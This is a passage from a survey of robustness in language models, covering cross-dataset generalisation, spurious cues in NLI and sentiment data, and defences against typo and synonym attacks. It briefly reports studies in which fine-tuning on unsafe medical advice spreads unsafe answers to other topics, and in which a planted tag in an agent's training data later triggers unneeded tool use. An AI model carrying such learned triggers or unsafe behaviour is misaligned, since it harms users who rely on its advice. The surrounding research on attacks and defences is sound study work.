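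A model that lies above the line is not necessarily more accurate on new datasets. The best fine-tuned model scored about as well on the other datasets as the best prompted one, while beating it by more than 10 points on SQuAD, so a user with a new kind of text would have had no reason to prefer either. One would also expect a model that has never trained on SQuAD to lie above a line drawn through models that have, because SQuAD is as new to it as the other 15 datasets and it has no advantage from training to lose.

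Calderon and colleagues found the same trade-off with GPT-4, prompted with four examples. On the task of finding opinions about particular features, it averaged 51.0 when the examples came from the same domain as the test and 47.9 when they did not. The best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2, a much larger drop that left it with about the same score as GPT-4.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) later found a similar line for behaviour, after fine-tuning five language models on unsafe medical advice with many different training settings. After the same transformation, one line for all five models predicted the share of unsafe answers to do-it-yourself questions from the share on medical questions, accounting for 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less reliable. The choice of which layers to train did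 change the slope, which was 0.37 for the last three layers alone and 0.63 for the first three alone, so less of the unsafe behaviour carried over when only the last three were trained.

### Does success on one new dataset predict success on another?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one new NLI dataset also does well on others, as the accuracy line might suggest. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and the newer OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on seven other datasets. They left out neutral pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows results for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

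| Test dataset | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (photo captions; the source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI (ten genres of speech and writing) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE (general text) | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS (built to defeat three common shortcuts) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI (written by people to fool models) | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
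| PAWS (similar wording, often different meaning) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT appears to have learned the task when tested only on MNLI, but appears to have learned nothing when tested only on PAWS. The choice of dataset also decides which model looks more robust, since OPT is 16 points ahead of the other model on SciTail and 20 points behind it on PAWS. Three of the seven datasets (HANS, ANLI and PAWS) were built to make models fail, so low scores on them are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary text. But SciTail and WNLI were not built that way, and the ranking of the two models also changes between them.

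Comparing final scores is a crude test, because a model that is better overall will tend to be better everywhere. Boglioni and colleagues removed that effect with a partial correlation. They saved each model at many points during training. At each point t, they recorded its accuracy on the source, $s_t$, and on each foreign dataset d, $s_t^{d}$. They then fitted a curve $f^{d}$ that predicts the second from the first, and kept what the curve failed to predict:

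$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t)$$

Say that at some point the model scores 90% on SNLI, and models at that level usually score 70% on RTE and 60% on HANS. If it actually scores 73% and 58%, the leftovers are +3 and −2. The partial correlation between two datasets is the ordinary correlation between their leftovers over all the saved points:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

A value near 1 means that whenever the model does unexpectedly well on one dataset, it also does unexpectedly well on the other. If models had a general skill at handling new NLI data, beyond their accuracy on the source dataset, most values should be clearly positive.

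Some pairs of datasets had strong positive correlations in one model and negative ones in another. The pattern was no steadier in larger models, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made no consistent difference.

This is consistent with the accuracy line, on which source accuracy predicts target accuracy across many models. Boglioni and colleagues looked at what remains after removing that prediction. Some of the remainder is bound to be noise. OPT scored around 50% on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI, and changes in the accuracy of a model that is guessing will not correlate reliably with anything. Results after training on 128 examples also vary widely between runs. OLMo2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI after training on MNLI, with a spread of 25 points either way across three runs. Even so, a claim about robustness to new datasets needs evidence from several of them.

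### Detectors of AI-written text

The same experiment matters in practice for software that claims to recognise AI-written text, because universities use such software on student work. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four simple classifiers on measurements of style, such as sentence length, vocabulary variety and number of grammatical mistakes. They used two datasets from public competitions. PAN has essays, news and fiction, while COLING covers a wider range that includes scientific papers and peer reviews. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores.

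| Classifier | PAN → PAN | PAN → COLING | COLING → COLING | COLING → PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

Detectors trained on PAN are much less accurate on COLING, while detectors trained on COLING lose little or no accuracy on PAN. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may produce more robust detectors, or that COLING may be harder.

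The target drop supports the second explanation. The support vector machine lost 21 points when moved from PAN to COLING, but it scored within 0.2 points of the same classifier trained on COLING. Only XGBoost did much worse than its COLING-trained counterpart, by 11 points. Detectors moved from COLING to PAN seemed to lose nothing, yet every one scored 13 to 19 points below one trained on PAN. Human and AI texts also differ less in grammatical mistakes in COLING, so a classifier that relies on style has less evidence to use. Human texts in PAN averaged 14.1 mistakes and AI texts 6.4, while in COLING the averages were 5.3 and 4.5.

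There is a worse problem. F1 here rewards a detector for finding AI text, and AI text makes up most of both datasets. A program that calls everything AI-written finds all of it, and its precision equals the share p of AI texts, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With p at about 0.62, as in COLING, that is 77. For PAN, it is between 76 and 78, depending on the part of the data. If Pudasaini and colleagues calculated F1 the same way throughout, nearly all the transferred detectors did no better than this program or only slightly better, and XGBoost did worse. Even the detectors trained on COLING barely beat it on COLING. So the small loss from COLING to PAN doesn't show that these detectors are robust, since they had little accuracy to lose.

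### When the labelling rules differ

The target drop corrects for a harder dataset, but not for a difference in what counts as the right answer. Reasonable people define hate speech differently, for example. One team might label any demeaning generalisation about a group as hateful, while another reserves the label for slurs and calls for violence. "Women can't drive" would then be labelled hateful only in the first team's dataset. If a tenth of the posts in the second team's dataset are hateful under the first definition but not the second, a model that has learned the first definition perfectly can score at most 90% on that dataset.

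Those ten points appear in full in the target drop, because a model trained on the second dataset learns the second definition and gets the disputed posts right. The model trained on the first dataset has applied its own definition correctly to new text, though its lower score looks like a failure to generalise. A change that raised that score would make the model worse by the first team's standard.

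NLI has the same difficulty in a milder form. Boglioni and colleagues dropped the neutral pairs because annotation policies differ between datasets. That removes one source of disagreement, but others probably remain. PAWS, for instance, began as a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. Paraphrases must entail each other, whereas entailment in NLI only has to hold in one direction, as when "a brown dog is running" entails "a dog is running" but not the reverse. In question answering, datasets differ in how much of the passage an answer should include, which is one reason exact-match scores tend to fall further than F1.

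Repeating the original labelling procedure, as Miller and colleagues did, avoids most differences in label definitions. For datasets that already exist, researchers can ask annotators to relabel a sample of the new dataset by the original dataset's rules, then score the model against both sets of labels. If accuracy recovers under the original rules, the differing definitions caused the drop. If accuracy stays low and the new dataset is no harder for a model trained on it, the original model more likely learned cues specific to its training data.

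## Why do models rely on cues that do not hold elsewhere?

During training, a model learns to use whatever cues predict the labels in its data, including cues unrelated to the task. In a tutorial summary, Chang and colleagues grouped failures on typos and failures on new datasets under one term, and suggested that these spurious cues cause both.

### A review classifier with two cues

A hypothetical classifier is trained on film reviews, half of them positive, and receives two cues from each review: a sentiment word, such as "moving" or "dull", and the name of one of two studios. The sentiment word indicates the correct label in 80% of reviews, and the studio name does in 90%, because one studio happened to release better films that year. The cues are independent given the label, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

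The most accurate classifier for this dataset gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds. For a cue that is right with probability p, the weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The word gets a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the studio name gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The classifier adds the weight of a cue that points to "positive", subtracts the weight of one that points to "negative", and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Since 2.20 is more than 1.39, the answer always matches the cue from the studio name. The word only affects the classifier's confidence, which is 97% when the cues agree and 69% when they conflict.

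| Test | Both cues | Sentiment word alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 90% | 80% |
| New dataset where the studio name predicts nothing | 50% | 80% |
| Same dataset with the studio names swapped | 10% | 80% |

A single learned weight causes both failures. Swapping the names flips every prediction, even though each review stays exactly as favourable. The classifier also does no better than guessing on the new dataset, even though the sentiment word is as reliable there as in the original dataset.

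Real reviews have more than one informative word, so the name affects only some predictions. If a review has three independent sentiment words that are each right 80% of the time, the name determines the prediction only when the words split two to one, which happens in 48% of reviews. Swapping the name therefore flips 48% of predictions. Accuracy is 94% on data like the training set and 75% where the name is uninformative, while using the words alone would give 90% in both cases.

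Some errors need no spurious cue. A typo that breaks "moving" into odd tokens can mislead a classifier that relies only on sentiment words.

### Answering without the first sentence

Much of the evidence for such cues in real datasets comes from NLI. The label describes how the second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to the first, the premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

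The cues came from the way people wrote the data. For each premise in SNLI, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses, one that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). They seem to have used a few shortcuts. For entailment, they made the premise more general, such as by changing a dog to an animal. For neutral, they added a reason or purpose. For contradiction, they used "no" or "nobody", or said someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example changed two running dogs to "animals outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a stick" for neutral. Length was also a clue, because about half the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

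In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same test on ten datasets, and their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The table shows five of the ten.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MNLI | Crowd workers | 35.5% | 55.5% |
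| SPR | Templates | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

Relative to the score for the most common label, the classifier's gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. On SPR, which concerns the roles people and things play in an event, the classifier beat the best published system that used both sentences, which scored 80.6%. But some of that success may come from ordinary knowledge. "The judge was aware of the dismissing" is probably true whatever the premise is, and Poliak and colleagues accept that knowing this could count as understanding language.

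These scores show that cues are available, but not that a normal model uses them. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). One of the strongest models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap fits that conclusion, though hard examples may also include more debatable labels. The full model must also have used the premise a good deal, because it got most of the hard examples right and the hypothesis-only classifier got none.

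The cues are still in the data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small newer model scored 61.6% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. A model that sees both sentences could get the same examples right by comparing them, so the paper's claim that accuracy up to 61.6% probably reflects spurious cues doesn't follow. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar cues when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses may share cues that SNLI's lack.

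### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

A model that judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis can take the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In MNLI's training data, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs where the answer was entailment and 261 where it was not, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation only in the premise (for example, the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care"), so a model could handle those with a second shortcut.

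The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. It tests the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and each of the three gives the right answer for half of its pairs. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS after training on MNLI. HANS has only two labels, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is ... | Example where it fails | Accuracy where it works | Accuracy where it fails |
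|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause or phrase from the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI. If it merely found HANS difficult, its scores there would be closer to 50%, so 4% and 16% suggest that it consistently applied a wrong rule. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in the first example, BERT got none right. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, after the researchers excluded the many who failed simple control questions, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers made mistakes about equally often on both labels.

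The same shortcut could explain some results in earlier sections, such as BERT accepting scrambled questions as duplicates and reading-comprehension systems choosing the distracting sentence that shared the most words with the question. A model that relies on a spurious cue can wrongly change its answer when an edit changes only the cue, and wrongly keep its answer when an edit changes the meaning but leaves the cue alone.

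BERT was capable of better. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to its training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and it then scored almost 100% on HANS and slightly higher on MNLI. This suggests that BERT could represent word order well enough but that MNLI gave it little reason to use it. The lesson carried over unevenly to sentence types left out of the extra training. BERT reached 98% on one type ("The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail that the lawyer saw the banker) but 0% on passive sentences. (A later section covers training methods that discount known cues.)

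### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word overlap misleading | 5% | 28% | 55% |
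| of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The better runs could not be identified from their MNLI scores. On average, two runs also gave the same answer on 93.1% of MNLI examples. A comparison of two models on HANS that used only one run of each could therefore easily be decided by chance.

The result also complicates the two-cue example, in which ignoring the studio name lowers the classifier's score by ten points on data from the same source as its training data. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards using the name. The BERT runs that relied less on word overlap scored almost as well on MNLI as the others, so training did little to favour either kind of run, and chance seems to have determined how much each one relied on overlap. Chance does not explain all the failures, though, since every run failed on passives.

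*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues. They found that the runs that did relatively well on word overlap and the runs that failed occupy separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. The failed runs had apparently settled on a different solution, rather than being at an earlier stage of learning the same one.

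### Features that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small edits fool image classifiers by changing features that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. Many researchers had treated such errors as flukes of limited data or of high-dimensional inputs.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f assign a number to each input x. The feature is useful if

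$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging edit δ from an allowed set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

With the two studios coded as +1 and −1, the first average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the studio name is useful. If an attacker can swap the names, the second average is −1, so the studio name is not robust. Standard training depends only on the first average.

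To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They chose a wrong class for each picture, altered the pixels almost invisibly until an ordinary classifier predicted that class, and relabelled the picture with it. To a person, every picture in the new training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

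With wrong labels chosen at random, the new classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. A little of this may have come from visible features that correlated with the wrong labels. In a stricter version, every picture of one class got the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A classifier that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs.

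The experiment is convincing but uses only images, so it does not show whether synonym attacks on text might work in a similar way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and another researcher has built some adversarial examples that do not use predictive features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, in which networks pack more features into their neurons than they can keep separate.

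A feature can be fragile without being a spurious cue in the sense used so far. The pixel patterns kept working on new, unedited photographs, so they might cause no trouble until someone tampers with them. Conversely, the length of an SNLI hypothesis is a poor guide to the label in a dataset with other writing habits, but a typo or a synonym barely changes that length. The studio name causes both failures because it is easy to edit and its meaning changes from one dataset to the next.

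### Which cues count as spurious?

Wang and colleagues found that some researchers define a spurious feature as one that does not causally affect the label, while others define it as a rule that works for most examples but not in general.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. Even "amazing" shouldn't, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that the word is useful when the only aim is to sort film reviews accurately, but they consider it a distraction when the aim is to build or test a system that understands language.

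They model how cues get into a dataset as follows. At first, "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Whoever collects the data then rejects a negative review containing the word with probability r. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the positive share is

$$p = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With r = 0.2, this is 55.6%. To test whether the share differs from 50% by more than chance, they compute

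$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of times the word occurs. A share of 55.6% gives z = 1.1 with 100 occurrences, which is unremarkable, and z = 11 with 10,000, which is overwhelming. Gardner and colleagues say that larger datasets increasingly depart from their ideal. More precisely, the bias stays at 55.6% and becomes easier to detect, presumably for a model as well as for a statistician.

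They found a very large number of such cues on SNLI, even words like "for" and "to". SNLI has three labels, and they used a stricter threshold because they were testing 28,000 words. They then gave a trained model one word at a time as its whole input. The 50 words most strongly tied to contradiction raised the model's probability for that label by 12.5 points more than the 50 words least tied to it. The gap for entailment was 14.7 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in a full sentence could be quite different.

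Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied to Gardner and colleagues with the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers in a dataset tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, so both are spurious by Gardner and colleagues' standard. But other reviewers might dislike pizza, while almost any reviewer would use "amazing" as praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

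Eisenstein made this precise with a toy grammar in which α measures how strongly reviewers prefer pizza to sushi. The chance that a pizza review is positive is (1 + α)/2, so α = 0.8 gives 90%, as reliable as the studio name. Collecting equal numbers of good and bad reviews of each food sets α to zero and removes the cue. Removing the link between "delicious" and praise is much harder, because people would have to negate half of all their sentences, writing "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". In such a dataset no single word would predict the label, yet changing one word could still reverse it. A correlation alone therefore can't show that a cue is spurious, and judging whether the label depends on the cue requires knowledge of the task.

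For robustness, Eisenstein's distinction seems more useful. Tastes in food and the fortunes of film studios vary from one dataset to another, while the meaning of "amazing" rarely does. But many cues fall between these two kinds. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most features that researchers call spurious affect the label without fully determining it. For example, "not" is far too strong a sign of contradiction in SNLI, but deleting it from a hypothesis often changes the correct answer, so a model trained to ignore it would make new mistakes.

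### Do newer models still pick up such cues?

Models don't always use a cue that predicts the label in their data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI and kept those that predicted a label. "Never", for instance, multiplied the odds of contradiction by 2.86. They then had GPT-4o edit each pattern out of real examples without changing how the two sentences were related, and checked whether a classifier became less confident in the associated label. BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa did not respond to some cues for contradiction that affected BERT. On film reviews, the method found no pattern that the classifiers used, although it could have missed some that the language model never proposed.

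Agents that use tools also pick up cues unevenly. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned by trial and error when to search the web and when to run code. The researchers planted an arbitrary tag in its factual training questions, where searching helps. When the tag later appeared in mathematics problems, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one benchmark and 39.2 on GSM8K. Planting a code-related tag in the mathematics training had almost no effect on factual questions. The agent had improved steadily on factual questions during training but hardly at all on mathematics, so it may have picked up a cue only where it was learning the task.

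Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a less obvious cue, sentence structure, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, with each kind of fact written in its own sequence of parts of speech. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Wording of the prompt | Structure used for this kind of fact | Structure used for another kind |
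|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Antonyms did no more harm than synonyms as long as the prompt's structure stayed the same, and the smaller models gave similar results. But the experiment's design made it hard for models to avoid relying on structure. The researchers deliberately kept the prompts vague, saying only that one thing had some association with another, so structure was one of the few clues to which fact the model should give.

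Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this special training, using prompts from Flan, a public collection of instructions for training language models. These results are more relevant but less clear. In a test that replaced the original words with synonyms, the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when the prompt's structure came from a different task. In the same test on NLI, the score of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%. On tweets, its score with synonyms did not change, but its score with antonyms fell from 67% to 22%. All its tweet scores are close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests there were very few test items. The researchers describe GPT-4o's results on tweets only as suggestive.

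Word overlap may still matter. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do better on NLI with metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. But the pairs with less overlap also tended to be longer and may simply have been harder. HANS avoids that problem by including pairs where the overlap points to the wrong answer.

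## Can a model be made to withstand small changes?

BERT stopped making most of its word-overlap errors on HANS once researchers added sentences like those in HANS to its training data. Researchers can use the same method, called data augmentation, for typos and synonyms by editing some of the training texts, keeping their labels and training the model on both versions. Augmentation alone gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the worst edit.

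### Training on edited text

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, made four copies of every IMDB training review, randomly replacing words with similar ones, and used them to train a convolutional network, a fairly shallow model that processes a few neighbouring words at a time. Its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%, and was still not high with 64 copies per review. The median review had 10³¹ possible versions, so a few random copies will rarely include the damaging ones.

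Typos give a similar result. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) let an attacker put one typo in every word. Under this attack, augmentation raised BERT's average accuracy on six GLUE tasks from 6.6% to only 12.2%.

Adversarial training replaces the random edits with damaging ones. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, write it as a min-max problem:

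$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \ell_\theta(x',y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss and A(x) is the set of allowed edits. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst edit, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the edits it finds. Training repeats this search as the model changes, so the search must be fast. Huang and colleagues used HotFlip, which is fast but can miss the worst edit.

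They could measure how much it missed by testing every version of a sentence. They allowed up to three keyboard slips per sentence in short film reviews, which gives at most 1.4 million versions of a sentence. The table shows the accuracy of a small letter-based network.

| Training | Unedited | HotFlip attack | Every allowed edit tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
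| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds (explained below) | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

An exhaustive test found a damaging edit for about two-thirds of the sentences that the adversarially trained model had classified correctly. HotFlip had found so few that adversarial training seemed to have almost solved the problem. In one case that HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the model's label from negative to positive.

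The gap was much smaller for synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions. The adversarially trained model scored 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% in the exhaustive test. But a model with ordinary training already scored 69.8% in the exhaustive test, so there was less to gain.

### Perturbing the word vectors instead

Searching for real replacement words is slow, so a common shortcut is to perturb the embeddings. The program adds a small random vector δ to a text's embeddings and computes which direction of change raises the loss fastest. It moves δ a step in that direction and shortens it if its length exceeds a set limit. After a few steps, the model trains on both the original and the perturbed embeddings. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a version for systems that pick out names in text.

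Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared several kinds of training for BERT on film reviews. The attack columns give the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks, so lower is better.

| Training | Attacks, MR | Attacks, IMDB | Clean accuracy, MR | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Minutes to train, IMDB |
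|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 79 |
| Back-translated paraphrases | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 211 |
| Synonym attack (A2T) | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 92.6% | 1,601 |
| A2T with substitutes from a language model | 57.2% | 49.2% | 83.9% | 92.7% | 1,494 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 158 |

Perturbing the embeddings gave the best clean accuracy but hardly any protection. On IMDB, attacks succeeded slightly more often than they did against ordinary BERT. The perturbed vectors don't correspond to real words. The limit on δ was also only 0.003, probably far less than the distance between a word and its synonym, so the training may never have covered the changes that attackers make.

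Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on real word substitutions gives the most robustness, but their figures don't clearly show this. Back-translation, which involves no attack, did about as well on MR and better on IMDB, and took about a seventh of the time. They suggest it did better on IMDB because the long reviews there produce more varied paraphrases.

### Correcting the text first

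The spelling repairs that Zhu and colleagues tried on finished language models mostly failed, but a corrector trained in advance on the right kind of text has done better. Pruthi and colleagues placed a word recogniser in front of BERT. It receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, and uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" are therefore the same input, and the best version of the system scored 88.3% when an attacker swapped inner letters, the same as on unedited text.

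The recogniser's vocabulary had only 10,000 words, so it needed a rule for handling any others. Pruthi and colleagues tried keeping the unknown word as typed, passing it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing it with "a". The table shows the results when the attacker could use all four types of edit.

| Defence | Words wrong | Different outputs per 100 edits | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
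|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Recogniser, unknown words kept | 10.2% | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with a second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The crudest rule, which turns every unknown string into "a", made the most mistakes of the three but gave the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with the third column, sensitivity. An attacker who can make the recogniser produce many different outputs has many chances to find one that fools BERT, and the crudest rule takes most of those chances away. However, it lowers accuracy where names matter, because it also replaces names that are spelled correctly. On 200 examples of paraphrase detection, this reduced clean accuracy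 from 89% to 84%.

The recogniser was much weaker against an attacker who can put a typo in every word. Jones and colleagues found that BERT with the recogniser averaged 35.3% on the six GLUE tasks under this attack.

### Giving confusable words the same code

Some typos have no single right correction. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", so a corrector has to guess. Jones and colleagues avoid guessing by giving each group of confusable words a single code, which is the most frequent word in the group. BERT then trains and runs on the coded text.

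If all words had the same code, no typo could matter, but the text would be useless. If every word had its own code, nothing would be lost and "aut" would still cause trouble. Jones and colleagues look for a grouping that maximises

$$\gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}, \qquad \text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|$$

where ρ(w) is the frequency of the word w and B(w) is the set of codes that its typos can lead to. Stability is highest when every typo of a word leads to one code. Fid, for fidelity, falls when frequent words have to share a code, and γ sets the balance. The program starts with 100,000 separate words and keeps merging the two groups whose merger raises the total most. Putting the rare "abet" with "at" loses very little, whereas merging "at" with "about" would lose a lot.

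This also makes the worst case easy to compute. A short film review has about 10⁹⁷ possible misspelled versions on average, but for 66% of the reviews, all versions turn into the same coded text. Most of the other reviews have only a few possible coded texts, so the researchers could test every one. Averaged over the six tasks, BERT with this encoding was right on all allowed versions of 71.3% of the examples.

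The defense lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 86.2% to 76.1%. The drop was larger on MNLI, from 84.6% to 69.1%. On RTE, an inference test with two labels, the guaranteed accuracy was 49.8%, about what a program would get by always giving the same answer.

The guarantee covers one inner-letter edit per word. It doesn't cover "teh" for "the", because the last letter changes. The system could even give "teh" the code for a word like "tech", since deleting the "c" from "tech" produces "teh".

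The same method works badly for synonyms. Jia and colleagues tried linking every word to its near neighbours and treating each connected group as one word. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Processing letters or bytes

A model that processes single characters, or the bytes that computers use to store them, has no word tokens for a typo to break, but the letter-based models described in earlier sections still failed. Pruthi and colleagues found them more vulnerable to deliberately chosen typos than a model with a fixed list of words, whose accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit. This is another case of the sensitivity problem, because each misspelling gives a letter-based model a different input, while the word-based model treats nearly all misspellings as the same unknown word.

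Character-level models have a better record against random typos. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) trained CANINE, a character-level model, and three subword models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With a tenth of all characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. That error rate is high enough to put an error in about 41% of five-letter words. With whole words deleted instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%.

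They attribute the difference to tokenisation. At this noise rate, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. But the number of altered tokens doesn't fully explain the difference, because a deleted word moved a sentence's representation about three times as far as a misspelling that altered equally many tokens. CANINE, which doesn't split text into tokens, also lost 30% of its score.

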